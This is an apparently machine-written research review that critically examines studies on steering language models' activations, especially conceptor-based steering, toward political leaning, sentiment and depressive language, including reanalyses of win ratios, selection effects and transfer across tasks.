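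The studies also did not have clinicians or anyone else rate the steered text. Milano and Marocco acknowledge that no clinician checked their training data. Clinicians could read unlabeled answers, some unsteered, some steered toward depression and some steered toward general negativity. If they could not tell the last two groups apart, the steering would not be producing specifically depressive language.

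Severity is harder to test. Lee and colleagues found that their features became more active as the steering strength increased, and also tracked whether a sentence expressed a symptom weakly or strongly. But they didn't connect any steering strength to a clinical level of severity. The PHQ-9 divides total scores into five levels, from minimal to severe. A method for steering severity would have to produce text that clinicians place at the intended level, and reach the higher levels before the output degenerates. The range of usable steering strengths may be narrow, as it was when Hu and colleagues steered a model's answer about inheritance.

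## What happens when one method is tried on both?

Kim and colleagues steered political leaning in Llama 2 along probe weights, and Lee and colleagues steered symptoms of depression in Qwen3 along autoencoder features. Their results can't show which target is harder to control, because the models, methods and scores differed. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied one method to political leaning and depressive language, and to sentiment as an easier comparison. They steered Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT, which have about two and nine billion parameters, and analysed a Qwen model without steering it.

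### From a vector to a matrix

A conceptor is a matrix that represents a concept as many directions of different importance, whereas a difference-in-means vector represents it as one direction. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014), for an older kind of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Postmus and Abreu (2024) later used them to steer language models in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They picture a conceptor as an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, around a set of activations. The LessWrong post *a conceptor by any other name* notes that the basic construction has gone by many other names.

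Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built each conceptor from 100 contrastive pairs of short sentences. One political pair is "I support student debt relief" and "I oppose student debt cancellation". One depression pair is "Nothing interests me" and "Everything interests me". The depression pairs cover every symptom on the PHQ-9 except suicidal thoughts.

They recorded an activation x for each of the 200 sentences at one layer and computed

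R = (1/N) Σ xxᵀ

where N is the number of sentences. R records how strongly the activations extend in each direction. The conceptor is then

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any activation unchanged, and α is a setting called the aperture. This formula gives the matrix that minimises the average of ‖x − Cx‖² plus α⁻²‖C‖². The first term penalises changes to the training activations, and the second penalises a large matrix. A small α gives the second term more weight, so the conceptor lets less through.

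R has a set of perpendicular axes, each with a strength σ. Along each axis, the conceptor multiplies the activation by a gate between 0 and 1:

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

There are two ways to apply the conceptor to the model's current activation z:

- Replacement: z′ = βCz
- Interpolation: z′ = (1 − β)z + βCz

Here is an example with three axes, α = 10 (so that α⁻² = 0.01) and interpolation at β = 0.6.

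| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength σ | 4 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gate γ | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Activation z | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered activation Cz | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Interpolated activation z′ | 2.00 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

Interpolation leaves the strong axis almost unchanged and shrinks the weak ones. Replacement at β = 1 would give the filtered activation, which has almost nothing left on the third axis. Replacement at β = 2 would double all three numbers.

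In Gemma-2-2B, an activation has 2,304 dimensions, but with 200 training sentences, R has at most 200 axes with nonzero strength. The conceptor's gate is zero on all the others. Replacement therefore erases more than 2,100 dimensions of the activation, and interpolation at β = 0.6 shrinks them to 40 percent of their original size. At α = 10, the gates of this model's political conceptor add up to 197.3 on average, out of a possible 200. At that aperture, the conceptor keeps nearly everything that varies among the training sentences, including their grammar and first-person voice, and weakens the rest.

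### It strengthens a side without choosing one

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pooled left-leaning and right-leaning sentences when they computed R, so the conceptor contains no record of which were which. The product xxᵀ is also the same for x and −x. Suppose the first axis in the example ran from right (negative) to left (positive). The conceptor would change the activation (2, 1, 1) to (2.00, 0.70, 0.41), and (−2, 1, 1) to (−2.00, 0.70, 0.41). Politics would make up a larger share of each activation, but the sign of its political component, and so its leaning, would stay the same.

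The researchers intended the method to steer toward a concept as a whole, such as political content, rather than toward one side of it. So it can make a model more political or more partisan, but a user can't set it to "left" or "right".

The results of a forced-choice test fit this description. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote 300 questions on topics such as what the federal government's top priority should be. Each question had one left-leaning, one right-leaning and two neutral options, and they determined the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. In Gemma-2-2B, the best conceptor setting raised the share of left choices from 70 to 84 percent and reduced neutral choices from 8 percent to zero, so right choices fell from 22 to 16 percent.

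They then repeated the test with "You are a republican" in the system prompt. Before steering, the model chose the left option 50.3 percent of the time and the right option 44 percent. After steering, it chose the left option 54 percent of the time and the right option 46 percent, and neutral choices again fell to zero.

The balance between the two sides hardly changed in this second test. Dividing left choices by all partisan answers gives 53 percent before steering and 54 percent after it. Without the Republican prompt, that share rose from 76 to 84 percent. The conceptor stopped the model from choosing neutral options in both tests, so it would work against a developer who wanted a neutral model. In the first test, it also strengthened the model's existing lean.

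A later paper from the same group, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), helps explain why taking a side may be easier to amplify than taking a particular side. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues wrote left-leaning, right-leaning, undecided and neutral sentences on 24 policy topics. They learned directions from some topics, then tested how much of the difference between two kinds of sentence on a new topic those directions could reconstruct.

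| Difference on a new topic, Gemma-2-2B | Line between the two averages | Conceptor with ten axes |
|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 6% | 14% |
| Left against undecided | 64% | 69% |
| Depressive against flourishing | 22% | 51% |

The difference between having a political opinion and being undecided carried over well from one topic to another, but the difference between left and right mostly didn't. Part of this gap comes from wording, because the left and right sentences both use phrases such as "I favor" and the undecided ones don't. Still, the first row suggests that a political direction learned from sentences about debt relief and health insurance may not identify the left-wing side on a new issue. Depressive language carried over better, at least in short sentences that the researchers wrote.

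### What the steered text looks like

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues print three examples of text steered with the depression conceptor. The prompts are about feeling hopeful about tomorrow, being surrounded by people who care, and a friendship. None of the steered answers contains depressive language, and all three are as hopeful and affectionate as the unsteered ones. They have fewer headed lists and more repetition, such as a run of sentences that begin "It's the feeling of being".

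One would expect this from a conceptor that strengthens whatever the prompt supplies, so the examples don't show that the method can make a model write depressively. In a more relevant example from the follow-up, the steered Llama-3.1-8B continued the sentence "I can't hold back the tears anymore" by describing a heart breaking into "uncontrollable sobs". But the unsteered model also wrote that the emotions were "slowly suffocating" the speaker, so steering changed the intensity of a text that was already distressed. Sobbing over a painful event is also closer to grief than to depression.

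The political examples show a similar change in confidence. Given the sentence "I think the trial was rigged", the unsteered Gemma model suggested kinds of evidence the user could look for. The steered model asserted that witnesses had been threatened and that the defendant had confessed under duress, although the prompt didn't specify a trial. It invented these facts, much as Tam's model, steered with a different method, invented quotations. In another example, the unsteered model already agreed that Elon Musk was ruining Twitter, and the steered one listed more reasons.

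The sentiment conceptor also affected how the model described itself. When the researchers asked Gemma what it loved most about its family, it replied without steering that it had no family. With steering, it said that its family was always there for it and described annual camping trips. The training sentences are often personal statements, such as "I feel great today", so the conceptor may have strengthened the first-person voice along with the sentiment.

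### Results on new prompts

For the main test, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues gave each model 500 prompts per concept, 250 from each pole. They measured the win ratio, the share of prompts on which the steered output scores higher on the target than the unsteered output. They scored sentiment and political leaning with separate classifiers, and depression with a regression model that predicts a PHQ-9 score from a sentence embedding.

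In the sentiment results, a standard vector that pushes text toward positive sentiment won on only 16 percent of the negative prompts, so a win on a negative prompt must mean that the text became more negative. Similarly, a political win on a right-leaning prompt presumably means that the text moved further right. A high win ratio means that steering intensified the side that the prompt had introduced.

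The two baselines, or simpler methods for comparison, both add a vector. The first, called Addition, uses the average activation over all 200 training sentences. The second, called DiffMean, uses the average over both poles minus the average over random sentences, rather than the usual difference in means between the poles. Neither vector is built to favor one pole over the other.

The table gives the win ratios. The researchers don't report standard errors, but we can calculate how far each conceptor result is above 0.5, the win ratio expected by chance. With 500 prompts, the standard error at 0.5 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.022.

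| Target and model | Conceptor | Addition | DiffMean | Conceptor's distance above chance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 8.0 |
| Sentiment, 9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 9.8 |
| Political leaning, 2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Political leaning, 9B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 4.5 |
| Depressive language, 2B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| Depressive language, 9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.1 |

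The conceptor clearly affected sentiment in both models and politics in the larger one. The political result in the smaller model is weak, because a method with no effect would do at least as well about one time in eleven. For depressive language, the larger model's result is probably not due to chance, but it is only two points above both baselines, less than one standard error.

A win ratio of 0.60 is also a modest degree of control. It means the steered text scored higher on 300 of 500 prompts. The measure doesn't show how large the differences were, so a win could be a barely noticeable change in emphasis.

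Political leaning and depressive language both responded much less than sentiment, but classifier error may account for part of the gap. Suppose steering intensified the target on 70 percent of prompts, and the classifier correctly identified the stronger text 75 percent of the time. The expected win ratio would be 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. A less accurate classifier would bring it closer to 0.5. Political slant is probably harder to detect than whether a review is good or bad, and predicting a questionnaire score from an embedding may be harder still. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues list their reliance on automated classifiers as a limitation.

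It would also help to test a conceptor for something else, such as one built from 200 unrelated first-person sentences. It might make the output more personal and emphatic, which the classifiers could score as stronger sentiment or a stronger political lean. The researchers compared conceptors with added vectors, but they don't report such a control for the 500 prompts.

### The best of many settings

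The results look much stronger in an earlier comparison on 50 prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the conceptor reached win ratios between 0.70 and 0.82 at most layers, while the two baselines stayed between about 0.50 and 0.62. However, these ratios come from the best setting at each layer, and the researchers tried 63 settings for the conceptor (nine apertures with seven combinations of strength and rule) but only four strengths for each baseline.

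Choosing the best of many noisy results produces a high number even if no setting works. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win ratio is about 0.071. If the settings had no effect and their results were independent, the best of 63 would have an average win ratio of about 0.67, and the best of four about 0.57, using a normal approximation. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, which lowers both numbers, but the conceptor's larger grid would still give it an advantage.

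So chance and selection could account for most of the baselines' range and a good part of the conceptor's lead. Choosing the best layer as well adds to the effect. If ten layers each had 63 ineffective settings, the best of all 630 would average about 0.72 under the same assumptions.

The larger test suggests that only part of the earlier advantage was real. The 2B model's best sentiment setting scored 0.82 on 50 prompts but 0.68 on 500 new ones. Its best political setting fell from 0.74 to 0.53. Most of the sentiment effect remained, but nearly all of the political effect in this model disappeared.

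The researchers' own survey of settings supports the same conclusion. They varied where to apply the conceptor, which tokens to steer, how to combine the conceptor with the activation, which activations to train it on, and whether to steer once or at every step. Whichever option they fixed, the median political win ratio was between 0.38 and 0.52, so a typical setting did no better than chance, even though they had already excluded extreme steering strengths.

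### Repetition and incoherence

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues claim that conceptors produce far fewer degenerate outputs than added vectors, citing rates of 13 and 58 percent. The 13 percent is the lower of two rates for conceptors, and the 58 percent is the higher of two for added vectors.

| Method | Share of settings with degenerate output |
|---|---|
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |
| DiffMean | 30% |
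| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
| Addition | 58% |

The conceptor can be applied by replacement or interpolation. Replacement steered better than interpolation, but it failed more often than both interpolation and DiffMean. Its median win ratio for politics was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for interpolation, and its best was 0.74, compared with 0.68. Replacement also steered sentiment better. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off and recommend replacement for the strongest steering and interpolation for safer output.

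The rates also depend on the strengths tested. Interpolation never used more than 80 percent of the filtered activation, so some of the original always remained. Addition went up to five times the average activation, which includes the large offset that activations share. Unsurprisingly, this often broke the model. A grid with smaller steps for Addition would have produced a lower rate.

The researchers classed a setting as degenerate if its outputs were on average more than twice as long as the unsteered ones. This catches text that repeats until it reaches the length limit, but misses short answers that make no sense and fluent ones that ignore the prompt. They also inspected outputs by hand to check the threshold.

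### Can a conceptor do whatever a vector can?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that "any effect achievable by additive steering is also achievable by the conceptor". They base this on how much of the usual difference-in-means vector lies along the strongest axes of the activations. For sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten strongest axes of the pooled activations contained at least 95 percent of the vector's squared length, while axes from one pole alone contained about 10 percent. The pattern was similar for depression in these models and weaker for politics.

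This shows that the conceptor would let the vector through, but not that applying the conceptor has the same effect as adding the vector. For example, the activation (−0.5, 3) leans right because its first number is negative; a positive first number would mean it leans left. Adding half of the vector (2, 0) gives (0.5, 3), which leans left. Applying a conceptor with gates of 0.998 and 0.5, interpolated at β = 0.6, gives about (−0.50, 2.10), which still leans right. If the first number were 0, the conceptor would leave it at 0 at any strength, but adding the vector would change it.

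In a real model, the left-right direction won't coincide exactly with one axis, so uneven damping could shift the output slightly to the left or right, but the user can't choose which. A negative β under replacement would reverse the political component, but it would also reverse everything else the conceptor lets through.

In the follow-up paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues make the same distinction between scaling the components that an activation already has and moving every activation by the same amount. They compared the two with edits of equal average size and measured the effect with a fixed linear readout of the activations. Adding the usual difference vector raised the reading for the positive pole by 0.29 standard units on average and lowered the opposite pole's by the same amount. A two-pole conceptor with 20 axes raised both readings in all 30 conditions, but only by about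 0.03 each on average.

They also found that much of the advantage of pooling depends on how the activations are centred. If each one-pole conceptor uses its own average as the centre, it loses information about where that pole lies relative to the other. With a shared centre, pooling's advantage largely disappears. For depression in Gemma-2-2B, 20 pooled axes covered 70 percent of the difference on a symptom left out of training, while one-pole axes covered 51 to 53 percent with separate centres and 70 to 71 percent with a shared one.

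The usual vector may work better for a user who wants to steer toward a particular side. The original paper includes one comparison, on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pole conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Vector toward positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector toward negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Neither vector strengthens both poles, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present as a defect, but a user can choose the sign. Pushing positive on positive prompts and negative on negative ones would average 0.68, against 0.62 for the conceptor. The figures seem to come from a small test set, so the difference may not be real. But they show that the vector can suppress a pole, and that the conceptor's result on negative prompts was no better than chance. The researchers don't give the same comparison for politics or depression.

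### Do the extra directions help?

The main argument for conceptors is that a complex concept needs more than one direction. If so, a conceptor reduced to its strongest axis should steer less well. In the follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this on text generated by five models, using 596 prompts for each. GPT-6-Luna, a language model, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one, with neither labeled.

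The full conceptor won 47 percent of the comparisons, the single-axis version won 50 percent, and adding a difference vector won 13 percent. A plain prompt asking for the same effect won 74 percent. Ties counted against the steered text, so 47 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the full conceptor lost more often than it won. The extra axes didn't help on average, even for politics and depression, the two concepts that the researchers expected to need them. The full conceptor won 40 percent on left-leaning prompts, 33 percent on right-leaning ones and 48 percent on depressive ones, compared with 41, 35 and 52 percent for the single-axis version.

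The difference vector may have scored low partly because its strength was set too low. It steered every text in the same direction, so an effective vector should have won often on prompts from one side and rarely on prompts from the other. For politics, it won 14 percent of the time on left-leaning prompts and 11 percent on right-leaning ones, which suggests that it barely changed the text. A higher strength might have improved its score on one side, as happened with the sentiment vectors in the original paper.

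### How much the concepts overlap

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also measured how many directions the three concepts share. They took the ten strongest axes of each concept, V_A and V_B, and computed

overlap = (1/k) ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²

with k = 10. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 0 if every axis in one is at right angles to every axis in the other. For example, if k were 2 and the concepts shared one axis and had one each of their own, the overlap would be 0.5.

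Averaged over layers and models, political leaning overlapped with depression by about 0.20 and with sentiment by about 0.19, while sentiment and depression overlapped by about 0.34. The follow-up found the same order at every layer of five models. This fits Milano and Marocco's results, in which a model trained on general negativity scored high on a depression questionnaire. A depression conceptor will probably also strengthen some general negativity.

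The overlap of 0.19 is far more than chance would produce, though the researchers describe it as close to perpendicular. Two random sets of ten axes in a space of 2,304 dimensions would be expected to overlap by 10/2,304, or about 0.004. Since political and depressive sentences have little subject matter in common, much of the overlap could come from features that all the training sentences share, such as being short English statements.

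### Combining concepts with AND and NOT

Because conceptors are matrices, researchers can combine them without going back to the training texts. Jaeger defined operations that resemble those of logic:

NOT C = I − C

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

NOT keeps what a conceptor would have removed, and AND keeps only what both conceptors let through. If the two have an axis in common, with gates a and b, AND gives it a gate of ab / (a + b − ab). Suppose a researcher wants to target abortion but not LGBTQ rights, and an axis has a gate of 0.9 for abortion. If its gate for LGBTQ rights is also 0.9, NOT turns that into 0.1, and the combined gate is about 0.10. If the LGBTQ gate is 0.1, NOT turns it into 0.9, and the combined gate is about 0.82. The combination therefore suppresses axes with high gates for both topics and keeps those specific to abortion.

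Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this with forced-choice questions on Gemma-2-2B. Each question had four options: one that matched both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. Abortion and LGBTQ rights have an overlap of about 0.50. Steering toward abortion but not LGBTQ rights raised the average probability of the abortion-only option from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only option from 0.31 to 0.22. Steering toward both with AND raised the average probability of the option that matched both from 0.29 to 0.34.

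The results for the other pair, politics and sentiment, are less convincing. Steering toward sentiment but not politics raised the sentiment option from 0.27 to 0.33, but this came mainly from the neutral option, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The political option stayed near its unsteered level, so applying NOT to the political conceptor didn't visibly reduce political answers, as someone trying to make a model less partisan would want. All these figures come from the best setting for each method, so selection may also have inflated them.

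For depression, the most useful combination of conceptors would be "depression but not sentiment", which would remove the directions shared with general negativity and keep those specific to symptoms such as fatigue and self-blame. If the steered text still became more depressive, that would be evidence that the method can produce more than a gloomy tone. The researchers had both conceptors but report no test of this combination.

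### Choosing a layer with the quota

To decide where to steer, researchers often train a probe at every layer, which requires labelled data. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose a shortcut called the quota, which is the average of the conceptor's gates over all d dimensions:

q = (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_d) / d

In the earlier example with three axes, the quota is (0.998 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. For the political conceptor in Gemma-2-2B, it is 197.3 / 2,304, or about 0.086.

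Across layers, the quota correlated with the AUC of probes trained on public datasets. On a dataset of hyperpartisan news, the correlation was 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.95 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.89 in Qwen. The highest correlation, 0.96, was for posts about depression in Qwen. A high correlation can arise simply because both numbers change steadily with depth, so these values alone don't show that one is a reliable guide to the other.

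The follow-up addressed this with five models and six datasets. The average correlation was 0.79, but it fell to 0.22 after adjusting for depth and the overall spread of the activations. Choosing the layer with the highest quota gave a probe AUC that was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than always choosing the middle layer. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore no longer treat the highest quota as a dependable rule for choosing a layer.

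Kim and colleagues found in Llama 2 that a good layer for a probe isn't necessarily good for steering. In the original paper, the political conceptor's advantage over the baselines was largest between layers 15 and 24, which the researchers link to the structure of political activations there. But for the forced-choice test with the Republican prompt, the setting they report was at layer 9.

They also use the quota to rank the concepts by complexity, with sentiment the simplest and depression the most complex. In Gemma-2-2B, the sums behind the quotas are 196.4 for sentiment, 197.3 for politics and 197.8 for depression. The number of training sentences limits these sums to 200, and values so close to the limit give little information about complexity. In Qwen, the sums are further apart, at 188.7, 191.5 and 193.8, but in the same order.

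### What the depression probes detected

Two of the public datasets contain Reddit posts related to depression, and the probes gave very different results on them. On the Reddit Depression dataset, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so the probes separated the two classes almost perfectly. On the Clinical Depression dataset, it was between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above chance.

The difference probably comes from the labels. In the first dataset, a post counts as depressive if it came from a depression forum. A probe can identify such posts by their topic, presumably even those written by well-wishers.

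The second dataset labels users rather than individual posts. Everyone who posts in mental health forums is in the positive class, and all their posts in the dataset count as examples of depression, even a question about which bus goes to the stadium. The training and test sets contain different users, so a probe can't succeed by recognising someone's style. One would expect a low AUC if most of the posts have little to do with mental health.

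Neither dataset contains clinical diagnoses. People can post in a depression forum without having depression, and most people who have it may never post in one. The labels therefore don't justify the word "clinical" in the second dataset's name. In the follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues renamed that dataset Cross-cultural Reddit and described the labels in both datasets as proxies, not diagnoses.

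The political dataset has a similar mismatch. It separates hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones, and a hyperpartisan article can be on the left or the right. A probe trained on it therefore measures how partisan a text is, which is close to what a two-pole political conceptor strengthens. The probe can't show whether a layer distinguishes left from right.

The two AUCs for depression suggest that a model can readily recognise text about depression, but they don't show whether steering toward such text produces writing like that of people with depression. To test that, researchers would need writing by people whom clinicians had assessed, including writing on ordinary subjects, and a comparison group matched on topic. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* comes closer because its symptom scores for new texts agree with clinicians' annotations, but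 it doesn't test the text a model generates.

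## How reliable is the control, and is it better than a prompt?

Kim and colleagues measured control as a correlation, Nadeem and colleagues as a fall in bias, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues as a win ratio. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it helps to divide controllability into six parts.

| Part | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Direction | The output moves toward the chosen pole |
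| Dose | A larger steering strength has a larger effect |
| Consistency | The effect is similar from one prompt to the next |
| Transfer | A vector built from one kind of text works on other tasks |
| Selectivity | Properties other than the target stay the same |
| Text quality | The output stays fluent, accurate and relevant |

Most of the general evidence comes from experiments on personality, emotion and writing style. It shows which problems to look for when steering political leaning or depressive language, but those problems may be more or less severe there.

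### Direction

Steering can move the average answer toward the chosen pole and still move many individual answers away from it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this when they applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They steered two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and scored each question by

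m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where y₊ is the answer that matches the target behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is a token's score before the softmax function. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the question's steerability. If the slope is negative, steering toward the behaviour makes the matching answer less likely.

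In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, which an average can hide. For example, if 55 percent of the questions have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, and the vector seems to work.

A negative slope doesn't always change the answer. If m falls from 3 to 2, the model still prefers the matching answer, but less strongly, so the share of negative slopes is not the share of wrong answers. But reversals also happen in open text. When Tam steered a model to the right, for example, it argued against repealing Obamacare.

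### Dose

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, tested whether more strength gives more effect. They used 14 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and steered them toward and away from five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they collected 500 short first-person statements that expressed it and 500 that expressed its opposite, and computed half the difference in means:

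v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / 2

One unit of strength is the distance from the midpoint between the poles to either pole. This unit adjusts for activations being much larger in some layers than in others. The researchers raised the strength one unit at a time until the text stopped being fluent, and recorded which layer and strength had the largest effect.

They then steered 13 of the models at ten evenly spaced strengths between zero and that best value, leaving out the smallest Gemma model because the method had failed on it. The models answered open questions about what they would do in everyday situations. In 89 percent of the 130 combinations of model, trait and direction, a linear fit to steering strength explained at least 85 percent of the variation in the trait score.

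This is good evidence of a graded effect, but the design makes a straight line more likely because the range ends at the strength with the largest effect, which leaves out any later decline. The result is also compatible with the S-curve that Bigelow and colleagues found, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight.

Steering may not have a gradual effect on a behaviour that safety training suppresses. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models as the models summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Sentiment and focus on a chosen topic both rose steadily with steering strength, up to a strength of 2. Toxicity barely changed below a strength of 2, by which point the text had already deteriorated badly. Depressive language or partisan advocacy could behave like toxicity in a model with strong training against them.

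These scores don't measure whether readers notice the difference. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. The study used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B because it responded best to steering in early tests, so an ordinary chat model might respond less. Each vector was the average activation on Reddit comments expressing one emotion minus the average on comments expressing the others, and was added at every layer. Participants rated six emotions in each text from 0 to 7, and an automatic classifier scored the same texts.

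| Target emotion | Human rating, no steering | Human rating, strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

People did see the change for every emotion except surprise. Joy reached its highest rating, 4.63, at a strength of 0.30 and then fell.

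The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement on individual texts than they seem, because each one compares eight pairs of averages, one pair for each steering strength, and averaging removes most of the disagreement over particular texts. The six correlations average 0.776. Diallo and colleagues describe this figure in the abstract as agreement on text quality, but they computed it from the emotion ratings.

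Readers often disagreed. A single person's sadness rating had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average of ten people's ratings had a reliability of 0.71. A test of depressive language with only one or two readers per text could therefore miss a real effect.

### Consistency across prompts

Part of the variation that Tan and colleagues found comes from the format of the questions. They balanced the training data so that the answer matching the behaviour was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", but steering still worked better when that answer had a particular label. The favoured label was "B" for one set of questions about corrigibility and "A" for one about whether the model identifies itself as a language model. A vector can therefore look reliable or unreliable for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

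The behaviours that were easy to steer in the Llama model were mostly easy to steer in the Qwen model too, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the behaviour or from the questions that represent it. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the activations that predict which behaviours will respond to steering. The experiments tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 contrastive pairs to build each vector and 500 separate questions to test it.

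One predictor is directional agreement. For each pair, Braun subtracted one activation from the other and measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. For example, if two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector captures a small part of what separates the two texts in either pair. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

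The other predictor is separation, the gap between the two poles' average activations along the steering direction relative to the spread around those averages. Steering was more reliable where the two groups overlapped less.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. Low agreement could also occur because the dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own straight direction. This matters for political leaning and depressive language, since each covers many topics or symptoms. A researcher could check for such mixing before steering by measuring agreement within each topic or symptom and then across them.

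Collecting more pairs may not help much. In most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one from 500 pairs. Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Braun tried seven combinations of instructions, worked examples and prefilled answers. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

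### Transfer to other tasks

A developer will usually apply a vector to prompts unlike the ones that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested a mild version of this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked on the changed ones, though the effect was weaker on average. The rank correlation between results on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

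Steering vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. The vectors may therefore be least dependable for steering a model toward something it rarely does.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested a larger change of task. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emojis, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived each vector from answers to general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100. A language model gave both scores.

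Some vectors failed even on the kind of question used to create them. In both models, bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the ten most effective traits. Rhyme, screenplay format, conditional expressions and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best on traits that affect a whole text. If so, a generally gloomy tone should be easier to produce than a symptom such as loss of interest, which belongs only in certain sentences.

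They then applied the vectors to 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email tasks. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headed sections transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

Some of these losses and gains could come from differences in scoring rather than from transfer. One language model scored the original answers from 0 to 100, and a different one scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Scoring both sets of texts with the same model and scale would separate the effect of scoring from that of transfer.

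### Selectivity

In the summarisation experiments, most vectors did not change unrelated properties of the text. The exception was toxicity, where steering toward toxic text also made the sentiment more negative in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering the sentiment did not make the text more toxic. Researchers who compare a depression vector with a valence vector could likewise test whether steering with either one changes the other property.

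Blas and colleagues found that personality traits moved together under steering. They summarised this as leakage, the average size of the correlation between the target trait's score and the other four as steering strength increased. Leakage was 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma-3-12B. A correlation measures how consistently two scores move together, so leakage doesn't show how far the other traits move for each unit of steering, although the paper describes it that way. A trait that rose by only 0.1, but in exact proportion to the target's rise, would have a correlation of 1.

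Psychologists expect that high neuroticism tends to go with low conscientiousness in people, but the side effects of steering followed that pattern consistently in only one model. A researcher therefore can't assume that steering one trait will also produce the traits that usually accompany it in people.

Human readers noticed side effects that the classifier missed. When Diallo and colleagues steered toward anger, readers also saw more disgust and sadness, and when they steered toward fear, readers also saw more sadness. The classifier's scores for other emotions mostly stayed level or fell, possibly because it divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so a higher score for fear leaves less for the others. Scores like these make steering look more selective than it is. A classifier that had to divide its score between "sad" and "depressive" would have the same problem.

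Some users will want to change several properties at once, such as a model's economic and social views. Subbiah and colleagues compared ways of combining two vectors. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the two traits. A single vector scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Model | Method | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Each vector at its own layer | 49.9 | 40.5 |
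| Qwen | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 |
| Qwen | Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 |
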